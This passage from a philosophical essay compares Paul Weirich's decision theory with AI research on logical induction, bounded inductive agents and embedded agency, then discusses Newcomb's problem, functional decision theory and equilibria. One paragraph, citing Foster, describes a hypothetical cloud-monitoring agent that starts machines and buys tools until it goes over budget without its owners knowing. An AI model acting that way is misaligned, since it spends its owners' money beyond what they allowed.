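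Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and a reasoner who gives it a probability of 50 percent will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking a limited amount. The polynomial-time limit rules out strategies whose running time grows too fast.

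They prove that an algorithm can meet this condition. They also prove that every logical inductor has certain other properties:

- If the late digits of pi are hard to predict, it learns to give a probability of about 10 percent to the claim that a late decimal digit is a 7.
- It learns to predict many patterns among mathematical statements, often long before it could check the statements themselves.
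- Its probabilities become logically consistent in the limit, as its thinking time goes to infinity.

The older argument for the laws of probability counts a person as irrational if a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from her bets, even if the bookmaker's only advantage is knowing a theorem that she doesn't. Logical induction considers only traders with limited computing power. This resembles Weirich's policy of excusing mistakes that an agent could not have avoided, but the limit on computing power is a more exact standard than his "reasonable effort".

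But that precision applies to an endless process, and the guarantees may take a very long time to have any effect. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It also does not decide what to think about, so it does not meet Savage's request for a theory that counts the cost of thinking. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task requires.

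### Learning to choose

Oesterheld and colleagues extend the approach from beliefs to choices. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, she picks an option and estimates her reward. A hypothesis, in their sense, is a rule that also recommends an option and predicts a reward. The agent is a "boundedly rational inductive agent" if she meets two conditions:

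- In the long run, her estimates are not higher on average than the rewards she receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than she estimates, she has tested it by following its advice, and its total shortfall in those tests grows without limit.

Suppose she repeatedly chooses between a new digit of pi and a sure payment x. The hypothesis "take x and expect x" is always accurate, so she can't keep rejecting it, and her estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and predicts slightly less than 1/2. It also passes its tests, so her estimates must rise to about 1/2 or more. By the first condition, her average reward must keep up with her estimates. If she can't predict the digits, she can do this only by taking the digit when x is below 1/2 and the payment when x is above it. She therefore learns to take the 0.6.

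Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet both conditions using only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. In each round, the algorithm holds an auction among the hypotheses and follows the highest bidder. Each hypothesis's past record limits how much it can bid. In the long run, the agent also earns at least as much as it would from any option that it can efficiently identify and show to be safe.

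The theory can also handle choices that involve predictions of the agent's own choices. Suppose she can take 1/2 for certain, or an option that pays 1 if her program chooses the sure 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent who always chose the better option would know in advance which one she was going to choose, and would therefore know that the other one was better, so no such agent can exist. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 1/2 almost every time.

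These results also concern only the long run. An agent could lose her first million bets and still meet both conditions, so we can't use the theory to judge the frightened traveller's single booking. We can use Weirich's principle, though the judgment depends on what counts as a reasonable effort. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could specify the best way for an agent to use, for example, ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem.

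### Agents inside the world they model

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys a more basic difficulty that arises because a real agent is part of the world she reasons about. Her model of the world has to fit inside that world, and she has to reason about herself as a physical thing whose parts can change or work against each other. Traditional models of rational action, by contrast, treat the agent as separate from her environment and able to represent it in every detail.

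Weirich's theory still relies on this idealization. His 2018 model starts from complete possible worlds and then shows how much of them the agent can ignore, but an embedded agent could never represent complete worlds. Demski and Garrabrant describe the obstacles to a theory of such agents but do not offer one.

The cost of thinking has become a practical problem for people who run AI agents. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes an agent that monitors a cloud computing service. When it detects a fault, it may start new machines and pay for diagnostic tools, and its owners may learn the cost only after it has gone over budget. Ordinary computing processes run until they hit a fixed limit, but Foster wants agents to work within budgets that reflect how much the goal is worth, and to simplify their approach as the money runs low. He also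 suggests judging an agent's decision by the information, time and resources it had at the time, which is close to Weirich's view. Foster bases this on Simon's work and leaves the formal theory to future research.

### Resemblance and influence

These similarities are not evidence that Weirich influenced AI research. Russell and Subramanian published their paper nine years before *Realistic Decision Theory*. The philosophers in their historical survey include Christopher Cherniak and Daniel Dennett but not Weirich. Garrabrant and colleagues review a large philosophical literature on logical uncertainty without mentioning him. Oesterheld and colleagues cite 33 works, none of them by Weirich.

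A common source, Good's work, better explains the resemblance. Good proposed the rule for imprecise probabilities that Weirich defends, and he gave Russell and Subramanian their starting point on the cost of deliberation. He had also recognized the problem of logical omniscience by 1950.

The one direct link is a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI alignment, that recommends Weirich's "Utility Maximization Generalized" to anyone studying utility maximization for nonideal agents. The post consists of one sentence and the paper's abstract, so it shows that somebody on the forum knew of Weirich's work but not that any researcher built on it.

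## Dispositions, unstable decisions and games

A program that does best overall may make some moves that look bad when judged alone. The same can be true of a person's dispositions, which are lasting tendencies to decide in a certain way. Philosophers often study this conflict through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969.

### Newcomb's problem

An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already guessed what she will do. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the guess was that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

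| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the predictor expected. Her choice cannot change the probability q that the million is already there, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000.

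Yet people with a disposition to take one box have much higher expected winnings:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theorists, including Weirich, evaluate an act by what it would bring about, so they recommend taking both boxes. Evidential decision theorists treat the act as evidence about what is in the box, so they usually recommend taking one.

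According to Morton, Weirich holds that it can be rational to acquire a disposition even though each act it produces may be irrational. Someone who hears about the predictor a year in advance should train herself to take one box, because the predictor will then probably put the million in it. But when the day comes, she gains nothing by leaving the $1,000.

Morton adds that in some such cases the decision is rational although the act it leads to is not. He gives no example, but a small change to Newcomb's problem provides one. Suppose the predictor fills the box only after the agent has made up her mind, using a brain scan to read her intention. If she decides to take one box, she gets the million, but carrying out that decision costs her $1,000. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, similarly argues that a person can have a reason to intend an act without having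 a reason to do it.

In his later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Weirich concedes that an agent who takes both boxes may have failed to prepare rationally. He still considers her act rational given her circumstances, even if her past mistakes produced them. Similarly, the man who sold his house in a panic can choose sensibly among the homes still available to him.

The well-prepared agent is harder for Weirich to judge. He says she takes one box freely, so she cannot excuse her choice by saying she was unable to take both. But a good predictor would probably have noticed if she were likely to change her mind at the last moment, so her disposition benefits her only if it is firm enough to keep her from correcting what Weirich regards as a mistake.

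### Is taking one box rational?

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue that the act of taking one box is itself rational. In their theory, an agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. A reliable predictor has an accurate model of that function. They compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, which both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. The agent therefore compares taking only the opaque box when it is 99 percent likely to be full with taking both boxes when the opaque one is 99 percent likely to be empty.

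This differs from choosing an act because it would be good news. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An evidential decision theorist may refuse to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares would have her smoke if she enjoys it, because the lesion contains no model of her decision.

They support this distinction with an argument about commitments. Before the prediction, a causal decision theorist would bind herself to take one box, because this would make the million more likely, but she would not bind herself to give up smoking, because this would not prevent cancer. So the two problems differ even by her own theory. An agent who follows functional decision theory gets the benefit of the commitment without making it.

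Causal decision theorists often reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards people for what they will do, however they reach their decisions. Anyone can win the million by predictably taking one box.

The best argument for taking both is that the contents of the boxes no longer depend on her. A friend who could see inside the opaque box would want her to take both, whether it was full or empty. Weirich argues similarly that when the predictor is certain to be right, an agent who takes one box and gets $1,000,000 would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both. The argument about commitments shows only that she should commit herself before the prediction. Burgess (2004) accepts this in *The Newcomb problem* and still recommends taking both boxes afterwards.

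Both sides therefore give the same advice to someone who has time to prepare, but they disagree about an agent who first hears of the problem when the boxes are already in front of her. The average winnings show which way of deciding is better to have, and a designer choosing a program for a world full of such predictors should take them into account. Weirich is evaluating the agent's act, however, and asks whether she did the best she could once the predictor had left, which the average winnings do not settle.

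In *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010), John Pollock, a philosopher who also designed software agents, considers the standard arguments on both sides of the problem incomplete. He argues that the agent should consider how the predictor makes the prediction, and that this supports a form of causal decision theory. In his summary of his book *Thinking about Acting* (2006), he says that subjective probabilities make no sense for realistic agents, who should rely on a causal probability defined from objective ones.

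The agent cannot tell from a record of 99 percent accuracy what makes the predictor accurate. Her choice today cannot affect the contents of the box if the predictor relied on an interview with her last week, but it can if a hidden trapdoor empties the box whenever someone reaches for both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider how the prediction was made, but they think an accurate model of the agent is enough to justify taking one box.

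An agent with limited information may not know how the predictor works. Suppose she gives probability c to a trick that makes the contents depend on her choice, with the same 99 percent reliability. Compared with taking both boxes, taking one gains her $979,000 on average if there is a trick and loses her $1,000 if there is not. Taking one box is better when 979,000c is greater than 1,000(1 − c), so even a causal decision theorist should take one box if c is above about one in a thousand.

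### When every option gives a reason to switch

Unlike some decisions, the choice of both boxes is at least stable. An agent who realizes she is about to take both will conclude that the opaque box is probably empty, but she still does better with the extra $1,000.

In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a penny. One player wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. In *Reasons and Incentives*, a chapter of *Equilibrium and Rationality*, Weirich (1998) imagines a player who wants a match but cannot flip her penny. Her opponent can anticipate her choice by replicating her reasoning. If she is going to show heads, her opponent will show tails, so she would do better with tails. The same problem arises if she is going to show tails.

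If a rational choice had to be free of incentives to switch, the player would have no rational choice. Weirich assumes in the 1998 book that every choice situation has one. He therefore denies that an incentive to switch is always a sufficient reason to switch. Pursuing an incentive is futile if it only leads to another incentive, without end. The player can easily show tails instead of heads, but doing so destroys the expectation that made tails attractive.

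An option is self-supporting if, given that the agent takes it, she has no *sufficient* reason to switch. In Weirich's view, a rational decision must be self-supporting, but the agent may still have incentives to switch. Since the incentives in this game are futile, they do not rule out either heads or tails.

The player's problem is easier if she can flip the penny and her opponent cannot predict how it will land. She then has an even chance of winning, whatever her opponent does, and no incentive to choose a side herself.

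Several options may be self-supporting, so an agent also needs a way to choose among them. According to the abstract of *Realistic Decision Theory*, she should pick the one with the greatest self-conditional utility, which is its utility assuming that she takes it.

Suppose the player wins $4 for a match on heads and $1 for a match on tails. If she fails to match, she loses $2 with heads and $1 with tails. Her opponent predicts her correctly 90 percent of the time. Her expected winnings depend on which side she is about to show:

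| | About to show heads | About to show tails |
|---|---|---|
| Value of heads | −$1.40 | $3.40 |
| Value of tails | $0.80 | −$0.80 |

She has an incentive to switch in both columns. The self-conditional utilities are −1.40 for heads and −0.80 for tails, so Weirich's rule favors tails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a rival proposal by J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett, which compares how much the agent would gain by abandoning each option. She would gain $2.20 by abandoning heads and $4.20 by abandoning tails, so their proposal favors heads. Over many games, she would lose less by following Weirich's rule.

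Weirich's rule first requires options to be self-supporting. Without that requirement, people following it would take one box in Newcomb's problem, because the self-conditional utility of taking one box is 990,000, compared with 11,000 for taking both. But an agent who is about to take one box has an incentive to take both, and pursuing it isn't futile, because once she switches she has no incentive to switch back, so taking one box is not self-supporting. The rule depends heavily on the distinction between futile incentives and sufficient reasons, and Weirich's entry still describes unstable decisions as an open problem.

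In Matching Pennies, the agent's choice changes what she should believe about her opponent, while other choices change what she wants. Morton reports that the 2004 book extends Weirich's approach to choices that alter the decision problem, and requires later acts to fit the resulting values. Suppose a lawyer plans to work at a rich firm for five years and then move to a poorly paid charity. If those five years would make her care more about the salary than the charity, moving would conflict with her new values, so she should evaluate the job on the assumption that she will stay.

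### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium assigns a strategy to each player in a game so that each strategy is a best response to the others. Suppose two friends want to meet but can't communicate. Meeting at a garden café is worth 3 to each, meeting at a station café is worth 1, and missing each other is worth 0. Both going to the garden is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both going to the station.

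Game theorists usually treat Nash equilibria as solutions to games, but the definition shows only that a player should do her part if she expects the others to do theirs. Risse (2000), in *What is rational about Nash equilibria?*, discusses several arguments for playing such strategies, including that an agreement to play them would enforce itself, since nobody could gain by breaking it alone. This argument does not obviously apply to two friends who have made no agreement.

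Morton credits the 2004 book with a justification for cases where the usual reasons are obscure. Weirich bases this justification on his account of individual decisions. In his work on games, an equilibrium is a set of strategies that are jointly self-supporting. If the friends can predict each other, one who is about to go to either the station or the garden will expect to find the other there, and has no reason to switch. The self-conditional utilities are 3 for the garden and 1 for the station, so both should go to the garden.

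This fits the abstract, which describes solutions as Pareto optimal among equilibria of jointly self-supporting strategies. An equilibrium is Pareto optimal in this sense if no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for another.

Players may still miss a better outcome that is not an equilibrium. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two people who reason identically and must each cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Each player gets $1,000 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. A causal decision theorist accepts that result. Under functional decision theory, both cooperate, and each gets $999,000 more than if both had defected.

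In his 1998 book, Weirich wanted to replace Nash equilibrium because some games between ideal players have no Nash equilibrium, such as Matching Pennies when the players cannot randomize. He proposed "strategic equilibrium", in which no player has a sufficient incentive to switch strategies. Every Nash equilibrium is also a strategic equilibrium, because its players have no incentive to switch at all. His later defense of Nash equilibrium is therefore compatible with the 1998 book, provided that the defense covers only games that have a Nash equilibrium.

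The café argument also requires the friends to predict each other's choices. Weirich keeps that idealization in full in the 1998 book because he wants to explain strategic reasoning. Ordinary people often have to guess. If one friend thinks the other is 80 percent likely to go to the station, going to the station is worth 0.8 to her and going to the garden only 0.6. She should go to the station, even though both would prefer to meet in the garden.

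### When a good plan depends on a later choice

A person may also fail to coordinate with her own later self. Morton asks about an agent whose best course is to do A now and B later, but who will fail to do B, with disastrous results. She could easily correct the mistake when the time comes, but she won't. Morton is not sure how Weirich would handle the case, whether or not the agent foresees her failure.

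Buchak (2009), reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, describes a person who would like to go to a bar without drinking but knows that she will want to drink once there. Suppose a sober evening at the bar is worth 10 to her, an evening at home 6 and an evening of drinking −20. If p is the chance that she will drink, going is worth 10 − 30p, so she should stay at home if p is above about 13 percent.

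Weirich's principle of acceptability may seem to give the wrong advice here, since it evaluates options as if the agent had corrected her unacceptable mistakes. If these include taking a drink she could easily refuse, the principle implies that she should go to the bar, even though she will drink there. Weirich can avoid this by assuming that she corrects only the mistakes that affect her present decision. A lapse she foresees then counts against going to the bar, just as it counted against keeping a bottle in the house. If she doesn't foresee the drinking, the verdict depends on what she could have known. After five visits that all ended in drinking, her optimism is a mistake she could easily correct.

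Pollock would have an agent evaluate plans instead of single acts, because the value of doing A can differ greatly from the value of doing A and then B. But in a review of Pollock's *Thinking about Acting*, Morton points out that agents who include their own limits in their calculations may need more complicated thinking than ideal agents do, perhaps enough to overwhelm them.

Staying at home because she expects to drink is an example of sophisticated choice. As Buchak explains, Bermúdez objects that this strategy overrides her future preferences even when they are the ones she ought to satisfy. The alternative, resolute choice, is to go to the bar and stick to her decision not to drink. This gives her the best evening, and someone assessing her conduct as a whole can fairly criticize her if she gives in.

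At the bar, however, she has to act on the preferences she has then. If she prefers to honor her earlier decision, she is doing what she prefers. If she doesn't, it is hard to see what could motivate her to honor it. This is the conflict between assessing people and guiding them that Bermúdez describes in his 2010 paper. Resolute choice seems compelling from a perspective that the agent does not have when she must act.

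In his book, Bermúdez goes further and argues that a theory can assess decisions only if it can also guide them. Buchak doubts this, because assessors can consider things that the agent cannot deliberate about, such as whether the agent has overlooked an option. Weirich needs Buchak to be right, since he offers his principle as a standard for decisions that people may reach without using it.

His treatment of dispositions also suggests that resoluteness can be useful. If practice at keeping resolutions lowers her chance of drinking from 50 to 5 percent, the value of going to the bar rises from −5 to 8.5, and she should go. She can therefore have good reason to become resolute before the evening begins. But this reason doesn't give her a reason to refuse a drink if her resolve has gone by the time she reaches the bar.
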